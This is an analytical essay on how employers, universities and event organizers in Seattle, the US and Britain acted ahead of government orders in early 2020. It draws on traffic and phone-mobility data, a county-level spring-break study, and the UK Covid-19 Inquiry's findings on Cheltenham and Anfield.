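Several companies promised to keep paying the hourly workers who served their offices. On the morning of March 5, Microsoft realized that it no longer needed the 4,500 hourly workers who supported its campus, such as cleaners and cafeteria staff, but it decided to keep paying them. Smith had raised the idea on a Challenge Seattle call, and said the reaction made it apparent that "if we went quickly, we'd give air cover to other employers." Microsoft published the decision 90 minutes later. Amazon made a similar promise the next day, covering about 10,000 people,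 and offered a month's rent subsidy to small businesses in the buildings it owned. Expedia, the Seattle travel company, also promised its hourly workers their normal wages.

These promises were generous but affordable. At an assumed $25 an hour, three weeks of full-time pay for 4,500 people comes to about $13.5 million, which Microsoft would have spent anyway if the campus had stayed open. OnMSFT's *Recap Microsoft put its employees first with coronavirus actions this week* quotes Smith acknowledging that a small business might not be able to do the same. A café outside the campus still lost its customers, even though Microsoft kept paying its own contractors. When Microsoft (2020) announced a $1 million donation to a local relief fund on March 9, it wrote that the new measures caused economic and social harm, especially to people who were already disadvantaged.

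Moving early had more visible consequences for F5 Networks, a Seattle company that makes networking and security technology. Late on February 28, its chief executive, François Locoh-Donou, learned that an employee had been in close contact with a confirmed case and had since been coming to work. The company's leaders consulted experts over the weekend and decided to close the headquarters tower, where about 1,500 people worked, for cleaning on Monday. They then felt they could not send ten executives to meet investors in person in New York, and on March 1 the company postponed an investor event scheduled for March 3 (F5, 2020).

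The employee tested negative, and the share price fell. Locoh-Donou told Fry that for a couple of days "it looked like a bad decision," but that he later had no doubt it was right. Share prices were swinging sharply on news of the virus, so some of the fall may have been unrelated to the cancellation. F5's sales for the quarter still rose 7% from a year earlier to $583.4 million, about $19 million more than analysts had expected, and MarketWatch's *F5 Networks tops fiscal Q2 views on strength of work-from-home needs* credited demand from remote work.

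F5's leaders acted before the employee's test result came back, whereas the NBA admitted a full crowd while it waited for Rudy Gobert's. Some alarms will be false when organizations act on possible exposures, and investors reacted to F5's decision before anyone could know whether the caution was worthwhile.

### Costco, Boeing and Starbucks

Costco, Boeing and Starbucks all belonged to Challenge Seattle. They had access to the same projections and calls as Microsoft, but they changed more slowly.

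Boeing allows the clearest comparison between work that could be done offsite and work that could not, because the same managers were deciding about both. The company employed 70,000 people in the region, about half of them at its factory in Everett, north of Seattle. Within about 32 hours of the county's advice, it asked employees who could work offsite to telecommute, and said that it was responding to public health officials. Its assembly lines kept running as workers fell ill. Boeing suspended production in the state in late March, after a quality inspector named Elton Washington died. The factory counted as an essential business, so the state did not require the suspension.

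Starbucks, unlike Microsoft, could not send staff home without giving up sales. It probably knew more about the disease than any other large employer in the city, having closed 80% of its stores in China during the outbreak there. On March 4 it restricted business air travel and stopped filling customers' own cups, to limit contagion. When a worker at a downtown Seattle store fell ill on March 6, the company cleaned the store and reopened it a few days later. It then offered affected workers 14 days of pay and removed seating. A Philadelphia barista's petition to close the stores had 37,400 signatures by the time Starbucks announced that it would rely mainly on drive-through service.

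Costco's warehouses also had to serve customers, who were crowding in for toilet paper and canned food. But Costco asked office employees at its headquarters, just east of Seattle, to keep reporting to work too, although many of their jobs were presumably of the kind that the county had recommended moving home. It dropped the request only in mid-March, after an employee in its travel department had died of COVID-19 and others had tested positive. Costco's leaders were paying attention to the epidemic, since its chief executive had offered early in March to find 40,000 medical masks for local hospitals within a day. The nature of the work explains most of the difference between Seattle's fast and slow employers, but management's choices also mattered.

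### Traffic and phone data before the state's order

On Thursday, March 5, the first full day of the Microsoft and Amazon policies, traffic on Seattle's major roads moved 31% faster than usual at 8 a.m. and 30% faster at 5 p.m., according to INRIX, a traffic data company. INRIX compared rush-hour speeds in the first week of March with the average for the same weekdays over the previous eight weeks. In San Francisco, traffic moved 7% faster at 8 a.m., and INRIX found no effect of the virus in Los Angeles, Boston or New York.

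INRIX attributed the jump to the companies' policies, but in its own data, 8 a.m. speeds were already up 6% on Tuesday and 14% on Wednesday, before the county published its advice or Microsoft sent its memo. Some people must have been staying home on their own initiative or with a manager's permission. Speed is also an unreliable guide to the number of cars, because removing a few from a crowded road can clear a jam. On Friday, with rain and several crashes, the 8 a.m. gain fell to 9%. GeekWire reported that the state transportation department was not ready to call the trend statistically significant.

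Phone-location data in *Impacts of human mobility* show a much larger change by March 16, a week before the state's order. Movement within the city had fallen by more than 60% and visits to transit stations by more than 90%. Not all of this was voluntary. The March 11 limit on gatherings also banned events of fewer than 250 people unless the organizers took prescribed precautions, according to King County's *Updated COVID-19 guidance for employees* (2020). Schools had closed on March 12. The University of Washington had chosen to move its classes online a few days before that. No order yet required office workers to stay at home.

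Seattle's traffic fell by less than the national average through much of the week before the state's stay-at-home order, according to Streetsblog USA's *Here's Exactly How Much Car Traffic Plunged in the U.S. Last Week* (2020). On March 20, two weeks after the city's largest employers emptied their offices, traffic was down 29%, compared with about 30% nationally. INRIX figures in The Truth About Cars' *Silver Linings* (2020) show larger declines that day in New York, at 43%, and San Francisco, at 51%. San Francisco had already been under a stay-at-home order for several days. Commuters to technology companies are only some of Seattle's drivers, and people who work at home can still drive to the shops.

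Traffic seems to have fallen a good deal further after the order. The University of Washington's *Measuring traffic performance during COVID-19* (2020) reported that the lowest daily distance driven in March was about 64% below the February average, though this is a different measure from INRIX's. Lasry and colleagues found that the share of phones leaving home each day in the Seattle area fell from about 80% on February 26 to 52% on April 1, which was still higher than San Francisco's 47% or New York City's 42%.

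*Controlling COVID-19 via test-trace-quarantine*, a modeling study, credits restrictions on mobility with bringing the area's first wave under control. It estimates that about 100,000 of the area's 2.25 million people, or roughly 4%, had caught the virus by early June. The model used phone data for the whole population, so it cannot separate the effect of employers' decisions from those of school closures, restaurant closures and residents' fear. Microsoft's claim in *Quiet collective* that its decision and the coordination among employers "helped slow the spread" is plausible, but the company does not estimate by how much.

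Any protection from remote work was unevenly shared. *Local-scale phylodynamics reveal differential community impact of SARS-CoV-2* compared the north of King County with the south, which was more socioeconomically disadvantaged. After the stay-at-home order, people in the south reduced their movements by less and for a shorter time, and the south had consistently more cases and hospitalizations. Many people there probably could not do their jobs from home.

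## Universities end classes in person

On Friday, March 6, 2020, two days after Microsoft and Amazon sent their Seattle office staff home, the University of Washington announced that it would stop holding classes in person from Monday, March 9. It was the first major American university to do this, and most others followed within ten days. Many universities belong to state governments, so they are an imperfect example of private initiative. Most universities also told students to leave campus, and those students could have carried the virus to new places.

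### The University of Washington changes its mind

For several weeks the University of Washington had told students that classes would continue because health officials had not recommended canceling them, according to EdScoop's *Coronavirus worry jolts U. Washington to move classes online*. The university had plenty of its own expertise, including a virology laboratory that had started preparing to test for the virus in January. The laboratory's director, Keith Jerome, recalled in UW News' *A year with COVID-19* (2021) that the staff had expected this to be "a waste of our effort and some money."

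An online petition asked the university's president, Ana Mari Cauce, to close the campus and start online classes. It gained more than 5,000 signatures in about three hours on Sunday, March 1, and had 13,204 by Monday night, according to KIRO 7's *Student petition to close UW Seattle campus due to coronavirus* (2020). The petition, *Close UW Seattle Campus Due to COVID-19 Death in Washington*, argued that the absence of reported cases at the university meant little, since an infected person might show no symptoms for two weeks or more. Many students also commuted across the county every day. The petition's reasoning was sound, and better than waiting for a confirmed case when few people could get a test.

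King County's March 4 advice also asked residents to avoid bringing large groups together. It left schools open, partly because children seemed to be at low risk of serious illness and partly because, as Public Health – Seattle & King County explained, closures are hard on working parents. Neither reason fits a university well. The county also said it respected each school's decision, and the Northshore School District, north of Seattle, announced that day that it would close all 33 of its schools for up to two weeks. The state health department was more discouraging and, EdScoop reported, did not recommend closing a facility with no confirmed case.

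By Friday the petition had more than 26,000 signatures. Cauce did not mention the petition in her message to the university, *To keep our community healthy*. She cited consultation with public health officials and their evolving advice on social distancing. "I am not saying it is not safe to be in class," Cauce told reporters (Young, 2020, *Universities in Washington State Halt In-Person Classes Over Coronavirus Concerns*). The university also announced that a staff member had tested positive, but Cauce said the decision came before that news.

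EdScoop reports that Cauce later credited both student concern and advice from state health officials for the decision. The dates suggest that the advice mattered more, because the university kept classes in person while the petition was growing fastest, then moved them online two days after the county's recommendations. Families were also pressing the local school districts to close, but most stayed open, following the county's guidance, according to KNKX's *UW shifts to online classes to protect students and staff*. Pressure alone was therefore not enough, and it probably worked at the university because the county's advice on large groups gave Cauce a reason to act and because college students can study at home without a parent missing work.

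The decision also caused little disruption or expense. The academic quarter ended on March 20, so it affected two weeks of classes and exams, and instructors could base grades on work that students had already done. GeekWire (2020) reported that the university paid $200,000 for a license to provide Zoom, a video-meeting program, to all its students. Dormitories, dining halls and gyms stayed open. The university also planned to hold its sporting events as scheduled, although the county had advised people at higher risk to avoid gatherings such as sporting events.

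Even this limited step led some people to take the virus more seriously. Daniel Radu, a senior, told KNKX that he had not thought the virus was "such a big deal" until he received the university's email.

### From Seattle to the rest of the country

Seattle University and Seattle Pacific University followed within hours, and Stanford followed that night. A few institutions had closed earlier, but only briefly and after a known exposure. Yeshiva University in New York had canceled classes on two campuses until March 10 because a student tested positive, according to *Coronavirus causes US colleges to close classrooms and teach students remotely*, a New York Times report in The Independent. In the same report, Yale denied that it planned to close and said it would rely on guidance from the authorities and its own experts.

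The federal authorities gave colleges little guidance. The CDC's advice to them on March 6 covered emergency plans, handwashing and sharing information. On March 10, Times Higher Education's *Coronavirus* (2020) quoted the agency as saying that decisions about closing campuses "should be considered on a case-by-case basis" with local health officials.

By the morning of Monday, March 9, more than 20 colleges with over 200,000 students had canceled in-person classes, according to WGBH's *More than 20 colleges cancel in-person classes in response to coronavirus* (2020). On March 10, the day the Ivy League canceled its basketball tournaments, Times Higher Education put the total at several dozen institutions with more than 500,000 students. These included Harvard, whose president asked students not to return after the spring recess and to study remotely "until further notice."

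The best count is in *COVID-19 observations and accompanying dataset of non-pharmaceutical interventions across U.S. universities* (Cevasco, North and colleagues, 2020), which used the websites of 575 four-year universities with at least 5,000 students each to record when each one announced that all classes would move online. Every announcement came between March 4 and March 20, and 73% came from March 11 to March 13. The March 4 date suggests that another university may have announced before Washington, which reporters at the time called the first. Online teaching started later. Hill's *US Higher Ed Set to Go Fully Online in Just Four Weeks* used data on almost 1,000 institutions and found that the largest numbers began on March 23 and March 30. Roughly half closed for some time beyond their spring break to prepare.

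Many universities made the decision in the same three days, and imitation may explain some of the timing. Bryan Alexander of Georgetown University, who kept a public list of closures, told WGBH that higher education has "a very strong herd mentality." *Tracking Campus Responses to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), which covers more than 1,400 colleges, found suggestive evidence that they copied similar institutions and responded to pressure from state governments. But universities were also reacting to the same news. On March 11, the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, a step that an older CDC planning document had suggested as a trigger for such measures, and the NBA suspended play that night. The dates alone cannot show whether universities were imitating one another or responding to the same events.

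*4 Colleges, 2 Weeks, One Choice* (Ellis, 2020) includes interviews with four college presidents that help explain their decisions. Two acted on a known exposure. Midland University in Nebraska learned on March 6 that dozens of its students had volunteered at a basketball tournament attended by the state's first local case, and announced the next day that it would move classes online. Union College in New York decided on March 10 to finish its winter term in person and then teach online for two weeks. It was about to announce this on March 12 when a staff member tested positive. About three hours after alerting students to the positive test, it had moved final exams online and told them to try to leave by Sunday.

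Claremont McKenna College in California had no cases. Its president, Hiram Chodosh, wrote "under/over reaction" in a journal on March 6 and felt there was still time. Two days later, after a series of closures elsewhere, he felt that something was imminent but could not reconcile this with "the lack of new science." The college announced on March 11 that most students would have to leave. Other colleges fairly clearly influenced the decision, though Chodosh had also been reading an epidemiologist's slides. Copying them may have been reasonable, since another university's closure could reflect information or expert advice that Claremont McKenna lacked.

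### Acting before the governor

On March 13, a week after the University of Washington's announcement, Washington's governor, Jay Inslee, signed an order banning in-person classes at all the state's universities from March 17. *Proclamation by the Governor* (Washington Governor's Office, 2020) acknowledged that many institutions had "already cancelled classes." It also projected that confirmed cases around Seattle would double every five to seven days. At that rate, cases would grow two- to threefold between March 9, when the university's policy began, and March 17.

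The order covered only the last four days of the winter quarter. It affected the spring quarter more, because the university had planned to resume normal classes on March 30 and the order ran until April 24.

Universities nationwide ended in-person classes a little before schools did and well before states issued stay-at-home orders. In *JUE Insight*, an economics paper on student travel, Mangrum and Niekamp (2020) report that only nine of the 1,326 universities in their sample had suspended in-person classes before March 9. More than 80% had done so by March 15, when almost every state had declared an emergency but none had ordered its residents to stay home.

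Universities that acted before a binding order did so voluntarily, but many were not private organizations. Of the 575 universities in Cevasco's data, 409 were public. The University of Washington is a state institution, and the governor appoints its regents. When it moved before Inslee did, one part of the state government was acting ahead of another. Still, public universities had a good deal of independence. In *Proclamation by the Governor Amending Proclamations 20-05 and 20-12* (2020), signed that June, Inslee wrote that public and private institutions had "unilaterally moved to remote instruction."

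Private universities moved classes online somewhat sooner than public ones. Cevasco, Roess and colleagues compared how long different kinds of universities waited in *Survival analysis of factors affecting the timing of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical interventions* (2021). On any given day, a public university that had not yet moved online was about 21% less likely to announce the move than a comparable private one (95% range: 2% to 36%). Public universities were also about half as likely, on any given day, to start discouraging students from living on campus. Universities in congressional districts with Democratic representatives moved earlier, but those with medical schools, hospitals or public health programs did not move significantly earlier than those without.

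Two of the study's other results are less informative than they look. Stay-at-home orders had no significant effect on timing, but nearly every university had announced its decision by March 19, when the first state issued such an order. The study also found that universities in states with more cases did not move sooner. But it counted cases on the day each university decided, so a university that waited would almost automatically have a higher count.

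Prairie View A&M, a historically Black public university in Texas, shows why some institutions waited. Dozens of its faculty did not use the online course system, and some students had unreliable internet at home. A private company ran the student housing and had indicated it would not refund room and board, so the university might have had to pay for refunds itself. Its president, Ruth Simmons, also knew that many students relied on the campus for food and safety. Simmons pressed for a move online on March 17, and told Ellis that "we've been temporizing for a time." The university let students stay in their rooms and eventually offered partial refunds or credits to those who left.

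### Sending students home

Teaching online reduces contact in classrooms. Emptying the dormitories also reduces contact on campus, but it puts thousands of people on planes and sends some of them to live with older relatives. In Cevasco's data, 82% of universities announced between March 9 and March 20 that they were discouraging students from living on campus. Only days earlier, the University of Chicago and Fordham had offered to support students who wanted to stay in their dormitories over spring break to avoid the risks of travel.

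Chodosh had wondered whether students would be safer, and less of a danger to others, if they stayed on campus. A researcher quoted by Indiana University's O'Neill School (2020) that autumn argued that once students had arrived, the public was better off if they stayed, because sending them home risked spreading the virus to their hometowns. That advice was for a later stage of the epidemic, but Chodosh's concern was reasonable because students sent home in March could have spread the virus in the same way.

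The risk of departing students spreading the virus depended on where they were going and how many were infected when they left. A student who left Seattle for a small town in early March was more likely to bring the virus to a place that did not have it than one who traveled the other way. If students were going to leave anyway, it was better for them to leave early, because with infections doubling every three days, a group that left a week later would include about five times as many infected students. This assumes the virus spread among students as fast as it did elsewhere.

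Universities had alternatives to sending students home. The University of Washington ended in-person classes but kept its dormitories open. Midland quarantined more than 60 students who had volunteered at the tournament and delivered their meals, which was manageable at a university of 1,400 students.

### The spring-break study

Mangrum and Niekamp also studied students' travel to and from spring break. Universities had set their calendars long before the pandemic. At 213 of them, the break ended before March 9, and students generally returned to campus before classes stopped. At the other 1,113, it ended later, and most students who left did not come back. Phone-location records confirm this difference. During early breaks, the share of campus phones more than 50 kilometers away rose by 20 to 40 percentage points, then fell as students returned. Those students left again between March 12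 and March 20.

The economists classed a county as "early" if at least a quarter of its college students had an early break. They then compared 120 early counties with 635 late ones, using a model of the form

$$g_{cw} = \sum_k \beta_k\,(\text{Early}_c \times \text{Week}_{kw}) + \alpha_c + \tau_w + \theta_{q(c),w} + \varepsilon_{cw}$$

Here $g_{cw}$ is the growth rate of confirmed cases in county $c$ in week $w$. $\text{Early}_c$ is 1 for an early county and 0 for a late one, and $\text{Week}_{kw}$ is 1 if week $w$ is the $k$th week before or after March 8 and 0 otherwise. The constants $\alpha_c$ and $\tau_w$ account for lasting differences between counties and for changes common to all counties in a given week. $\theta_{q(c),w}$ allows a separate weekly pattern for each group of counties with similar numbers of students, and $\varepsilon_{cw}$ is the error term. Each $\beta_k$ measures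 how much faster cases grew in early counties than in late ones in week $k$.

The two groups did not differ significantly before the students returned. Case growth was then 2.1 percentage points higher in early counties in the first week and 3.6 points higher in the second, before the gap closed. By April 30 the early counties had 20% more confirmed cases per resident. Growth in deaths also seems to have risen three to five weeks after the return, but this evidence is weaker, with the clearest estimate significant only at the 10% level. The pattern fits an externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who decide, because students faced little danger themselves but could infect older residents.

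The main weakness of this comparison is that early and late counties might have differed in other ways. Early counties were denser on average, but three outliers accounted for the difference, and removing them did not change the results. The economists also had no county data on testing, which affects the number of confirmed cases. The best evidence that travel itself mattered comes from how and where students traveled. In the first week, the extra growth was 3.9 points in counties whose students flew most, and about 3.3 points in those whose students most often visited New York City or popular Florida destinations. Cruise travel made no such difference.

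These estimates support keeping students from returning to campus after a break, at least for the sake of the college town, but they do not show that closing early reduced infections nationwide. Niekamp told ABC News (2020) that the study measured spread "in the county of their university." A late-break student who caught the virus in Florida and went home to Ohio would not have added to the count in the college's county, but could still have infected people in Ohio. If the student's home county was among the study's late counties, those infections would have made the effect of returning to campus look smaller.

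The results also combine the effect of travel with the effect of having students in town, since many late-break students were away while early-break students were back in their dormitories. A university could have reduced local cases simply by moving its infected students elsewhere. Mangrum and Niekamp advised universities to take precautions before sending students home if they closed again, but in March 2020 most lacked the tests to find infected students and had little time to look for them.

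## Events cancelled while national governments allowed them

In Spain and England, two large organizers called off events that the national governments had said could go ahead. Most of the American employers and universities that moved early had acted in line with official advice, even where no order required it. The GSMA, a trade body for mobile network operators, cancelled its annual congress in Barcelona on February 12, 2020, and English football's Premier League suspended its season on March 13. Neither cited a disagreement with the government. The congress had lost many of its exhibitors, and the league had players and a manager in isolation. In the same week of March, a horse-racing festival and a European football match drew large crowds under the government advice that the Premier League had been following.

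### Exhibitors leave Barcelona

The GSMA had planned to hold Mobile World Congress from February 24 to 27 and had never cancelled it in 14 years, according to ITPro's *Mobile World Congress cancelled amid coronavirus crisis*. Sony, Amazon and LG withdrew first. Binnie, Rosemain and Busvine reported for Reuters that Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone, BT and Nokia had also withdrawn before the GSMA cancelled the event.

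Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and BT are network operators. The GSMA represents such companies, and equipment makers go to trade fairs to meet them as customers, so each withdrawal gave the remaining exhibitors a commercial reason to leave as well as a medical one. A phone maker that thought the danger was slight might still have seen little point in flying staff to an exhibition its customers weren't attending. The withdrawals show that some companies were worried, but they probably don't show that all of them were.

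Staying away from a fair was also less disruptive than closing an office. Amazon had withdrawn from the Barcelona fair by February 12 but did not tell its Seattle staff to work from home until March 4.

The outcome was uncertain until the last day. Earlier on February 12, reports said that, after an emergency meeting of the GSMA's council, the congress would go ahead, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *MWC Barcelona 2020 cancelled* (2020). The GSMA's chief executive, Hoffman (2020), announced the cancellation in *GSMA Statement on MWC Barcelona 2020 from John Hoffman, CEO GSMA Limited*. He referred to the "safe and healthy environment in Barcelona" but said that "global concern" about the outbreak, worries about travel and "other circumstances" had made the event "impossible" to hold. He added that the GSMA's partners in the host city respected and understood the decision.

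The GSMA's wording had practical advantages, though it was odd to cancel an event in a city it had just called safe. The wording avoided contradicting officials with whom the GSMA hoped to hold the next year's congress. It may also have helped in disputes over money. Event contracts commonly excuse an organizer when holding the event becomes impossible, and insurance may cover a cancellation outside the organizer's control but not one made out of caution. A government ban is the simplest proof that an event was impossible or that its cancellation was outside the organizer's control, and the GSMA did not have one. It is only a guess that Hoffman had contracts in mind, though Major League Baseball's reference to a "national emergency" a month later also matched a clause in its players' contracts. When the GSMA addressed its Los Angeles event later in the year, Hoffman could cite "current government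 guidance" in *GSMA Statement on MWC Los Angeles 2020 from John Hoffman, CEO*.

The exhibitors had acted before official advice as well as before any order. On February 14, two days after the cancellation, the WHO published guidance that described "ample evidence" that mass gatherings can amplify the spread of infectious diseases. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry later quoted it, according to WSWS's *UK COVID Inquiry finds Westminster and devolved governments responsible* (2025), a report on a socialist news site. The WHO warned of infection at the event, on the journey and in people's home communities after they returned. All three dangers applied to an international trade fair and to the sporting events that Britain was about to hold.

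### What the British government told sport

The British government's advice to sports bodies barely changed for two weeks. The culture department, which is responsible for sport, described the sequence in a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). On February 27, the deputy chief medical officer advised the culture secretary that the evidence did not support cancelling large events, and that people with respiratory illnesses should avoid them instead. On March 3, the government published an action plan under which events should continue as normal. The department told sports bodies that there was no rationale for cancelling, but suggested that they prepare to continue "as you are," to hold events "behind closed doors," or to cancel or postpone them.

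The prime minister, Boris Johnson, was not encouraging caution either. At a press conference on March 3, he said he had been at a hospital where he thought there were a few coronavirus patients and had shaken hands with everybody. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's final report on government decisions, includes the remark.

On March 9 the department met the Premier League, the British Horseracing Authority, the Rugby Football Union and broadcasters. The sports bodies asked whether the government was likely to tell them to cancel events, and wanted to hear of any change as soon as possible because late cancellations cost more. They also asked for basic guidance because their own doctors knew little about viruses. The department gave no medical advice and told them to keep referring to government guidance. That day ministers also discussed banning large gatherings,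 but did not pursue it because SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group, had advised that a ban would have little impact.

The government still allowed large gatherings on Thursday, March 12. On March 16 it first issued distancing advice that discouraged people from attending them, and it did not ban them until the national lockdown a week later.

The scientific case for allowing events to go ahead was more reasonable than it now sounds. England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, told the Inquiry that he had felt there was "no good evidence" that banning mass gatherings would affect transmission, and that fans would crowd into pubs instead, according to the BBC's *Son's wait for answers over 2020 sporting events*. If cancelling a match moved fans from an open-air stadium to a packed bar, it could even do harm. The study of American arenas by Ahammer, Halla and Lackner, in which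 only home games raised local deaths, is some evidence against this. But basketball and ice hockey are played indoors, so the result may not apply to a football ground or a racecourse, and it was not available in March 2020.

The argument that spectators would gather in pubs if an event was cancelled also did not apply to everyone in the crowd. It assumed that they lived nearby, but people who travelled across a country or a continent to attend would mostly have stayed at home.

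### Arteta's test

On March 12 the Premier League announced that the weekend's matches would go ahead (Jones, 2020, *Premier League Confirms Postponement of Fixtures Amid Coronavirus Pandemic*). Three Leicester City players went into isolation the same day, and that evening Arsenal announced that its manager, Mikel Arteta, had tested positive.

Arteta had taken the test after feeling unwell. According to Sky Sports' *Arteta tests positive for coronavirus*, he had missed training that day and had last been in contact with the players on Tuesday. Arsenal closed its training ground, the whole first-team squad was expected to isolate, and Saturday's match at Brighton was called off. That night, the Premier League called an emergency meeting of its clubs for Friday morning.

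By the time the league announced its decision on Friday, Arsenal was not the only club affected. The Chelsea winger Callum Hudson-Odoi had also tested positive. Everton had told its entire squad and coaching staff to isolate after a player reported symptoms, and Bournemouth also had people in isolation, according to AFP's *Premier League suspended until April 4 amid coronavirus outbreak* (2020). Including Leicester, five of the league's 20 clubs were affected, enough to disrupt up to half the matches in a normal round. The clubs voted unanimously to suspend the season until April 4, "subject to medical advice and conditions at the time." The English Football League, which runs the three divisions below, also stopped, as did the women's league, all Scottish football and the England and Wales teams' friendly matches, according to AFP's *British football shuts down to halt coronavirus spread*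 (2020).

The sequence closely resembles the NBA's two days earlier, when one positive test ended a discussion about whether to play without crowds. The Premier League had even less claim to foresight than the NBA, because it had reaffirmed its fixtures on the day of the test. Overnight, the league had become unsure of having enough healthy teams to play, although government advice had not changed.

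The government did not object to the shutdowns, and the culture department endorsed them. In its statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, however, the department stressed that sports bodies made these decisions independently and "in the absence of explicit government guidance on large gatherings." An organizer that wanted to stop earlier would therefore have had to bear the cost itself, but ministers would probably not have opposed the decision.

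### Cheltenham and Anfield

The Cheltenham Festival, a horse racing event in the west of England, ran from March 10 to 13. It attracted more than 250,000 spectators, according to RTÉ's *Cheltenham and Liverpool Champions League game going ahead 'increased deaths'*.

Racing officials had been asking for guidance since February. After the government's emergency committee met on February 26, the culture department told the British Horseracing Authority that ministers had made no decision to restrict gatherings. It added that any response should be proportionate and avoid causing public anxiety. This allowed racing to continue and also discouraged the authority from taking visible precautions. *Horseracing officials feared missed Covid-19 update ahead of Cheltenham Festival* (Racing365, 2020) describes emails in which the authority's officials worried that they had been left out of a government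 briefing to other sports.

The Jockey Club, which staged the Cheltenham Festival, later said that it had complied with government guidance. In the BBC's *Cheltenham Festival 'may have accelerated' spread*, Martin Fewell of the British Horseracing Authority said it was "inevitable" that racing would follow the government's lead, because the government had said that mass gatherings "were safe to continue" provided people followed public health advice.

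The festival did not have to go ahead, as the Premier League showed by suspending its season on the festival's last day. But Fewell's answer does explain how organizers can use government permission to justify holding an event. The government's advice was that cancelling events would do little to slow the epidemic across the country. Racing officials took this to mean that their own event was safe, but a ban may have a small effect nationally even if a particular gathering infects many of the people who attend it.

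The official case count made the danger look remote. When the festival began, the UK had recorded fewer than 400 cases and five deaths, according to Insider Sport's *Cheltenham Festival and March sporting events face COVID criticism* (2020). The festival's average daily crowd was about 62,500 in a country of about 67 million. If the crowd had been a random sample of the population, it would have included

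$$62{,}500 \times \frac{400}{67{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.4$$

people with a confirmed case. But the calculation depends entirely on testing. If there were 100 infections for every confirmed case, the same crowd would have included about 37 infected people, most of whom would not have known it. The Inquiry found that Britain tested so little that officials had "no real understanding" of how far the virus had spread, according to Nation.Cymru's *Government 'chaos' and failure to tackle Covid cost 23,000 lives, inquiry finds* (2025).

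Liverpool's match against Atlético Madrid on March 11 carried a more obvious risk. The BBC reported that about 52,000 people attended, including 3,000 who had come from Spain. Madrid was already one of the worst-affected cities in Europe. Spain's league had agreed to play without spectators, but Atlético's supporters could still fly to England and watch their team at Anfield, Liverpool's stadium. Madrid's mayor, José Luis Martínez-Almeida, later called playing the match a "mistake," according to World Soccer Talk's *Mayor demands investigation into Liverpool-Atletico match* (2020).

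The BBC's *Sports events in March 'caused increased suffering and death'* explained that Liverpool could not have called off the match alone, because it was part of the Champions League and the decision belonged to a governing body such as UEFA, which runs European football. Steve Rotheram, the mayor of the Liverpool City Region, told the Inquiry that officials had classed the match as "low risk" and that the government had expressed no concern about it, according to News Wirral's *Liverpool match linked to spike in Covid-19 cases was deemed 'low risk'* (2023). Local leaders had little chance to influence national decisions. Hallett found that Rotheram did not attend a meeting of the emergency committee until October 12, seven months after the match. Health officers in the Bay Area, by contrast, could issue orders themselves.

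### What the events did

Tim Spector, who led the country's largest COVID-19 tracking project, said in May 2020 that local case rates had "increased several-fold" after the two events, and that the events had caused additional suffering and death. The government replied that population density, age, general health and an area's position on the epidemic curve could all affect local case numbers.

The government had a point, because SAGE estimated that cases were doubling every three to four days by the time of the lockdown. At that rate, they would have risen between 11-fold and 25-fold in two weeks even without the racing and football. A several-fold local increase is therefore evidence that an event spread the virus only if similar places without a large event saw a smaller increase. Tracing spectators who fell ill and comparing the genetic sequences of their viruses could have provided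 better evidence, but Public Health England could not confirm to the BBC that any tracing was under way. Some people very likely caught the virus at Cheltenham and Anfield, but it is much less certain how many did, and how many of them or their contacts died.

The Inquiry's report of November 2025 criticized mass gatherings mainly for the impression they gave the public. In a passage that Nation.Cymru quotes, it called the public advice of early March "weak" and said that the continuing gatherings reinforced "the message that close social contact was approved." On this view, Cheltenham also did harm by leading people who saw the crowds on television to conclude that they could carry on as usual. The NBA's suspension had the opposite effect, if Fauci and Murthy were right about how Americans took it. The Inquiry also concluded that Britain might have avoided a lockdown if voluntary steps such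 as social distancing and isolation had begun before March 16, according to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*. If so, large events in early March did more harm by encouraging close contact elsewhere than through infections among spectators.

### Permission as cover

On March 13, football and racing had the same official advice and the same news, but the Premier League stopped while Cheltenham held its final day of racing. The choice was not quite the same, since cancelling that day would have reduced the festival's total attendance by only about a quarter, and many spectators were presumably already there or on their way. Racing could also continue more easily, because a race can go ahead without a particular horse or jockey, while Arsenal could not play without its squad. The GSMA's position was closer to football's, since a trade fair needs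 its exhibitors.

Spectators at Cheltenham and Anfield had less influence over the organizers than Deutsche Telekom had over the GSMA in Barcelona. A worried racegoer who stayed at home left one empty place among tens of thousands, and if the ticket was already paid for, the organizer lost almost nothing. Deutsche Telekom's absence cost the GSMA far more.

Racing officials said they had followed the government, which in turn cited its scientists. In April the finance minister, Rishi Sunak, defended letting the events go ahead by saying that ministers had been "guided by the scientific advice," according to theScore's *UK government defends decision to allow sports days before lockdown*. The scientists whose advice organizers were relying on in mid-March lacked the tests to see how widely the virus was spreading. The Inquiry found that the policy of containing the virus had failed by March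 12, but that the scientists did not advise changing it. It also found that Whitty did not want Britain to be "the first country to abandon containment" and thought it best to wait for the WHO, according to the BBC's health editor, Pym.

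## What phone-location data show about Americans staying home

Unlike the leagues and universities, most people who stayed home in March 2020 never announced a decision, but many of their phones recorded where they went. Economists have used these records to estimate how much of the distancing came from binding orders. Visits to shops, restaurants and offices began to fall before most orders existed, and stay-at-home orders seem to have reduced them only a little further. "Mostly voluntary" is a fair description of the drop in restaurant visits, but a poor one of staying home all day. Some of what the studies count as private behavior was also a response to governments.

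### What the phones recorded

Mobility data are aggregated phone-location records. Many American studies used data from SafeGraph, which collected the locations of 40 to 45 million phones, about a tenth of the country's, with the owners' consent. SafeGraph counted the phones taken to each of about four million shops, offices and other places, and calculated the share of phones that stayed home all day. A phone's "home" was the square, about 150 meters across, where it was usually located at night, so a walk to a corner shop in the same square could count as staying home.

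Visit counts are only a rough guide to what people were doing. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) notes that a coffee shop inside a subway station may seem to have far more customers than it does. A household that shops half as often but buys twice as much each time looks as if it has cut back. The records are even less informative about infection. *Mandated and Voluntary Social Distancing during the COVID-19 Epidemic* (Gupta, Simon and Wing, 2020) points out that the records do not show whether people stayed six feet apart, wore masks or washed their hands.

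The phones' owners were not a random sample either. *Impacts of social distancing policies on mobility and COVID-19 case growth* includes the same warning about its data, which came from Google users who had opted in.

 

Even so, Gupta and colleagues found that mobility fell at about the same time and by similar amounts in data from several companies, including Apple's counts of requests for driving directions. So the basic pattern does not depend on one company's users.

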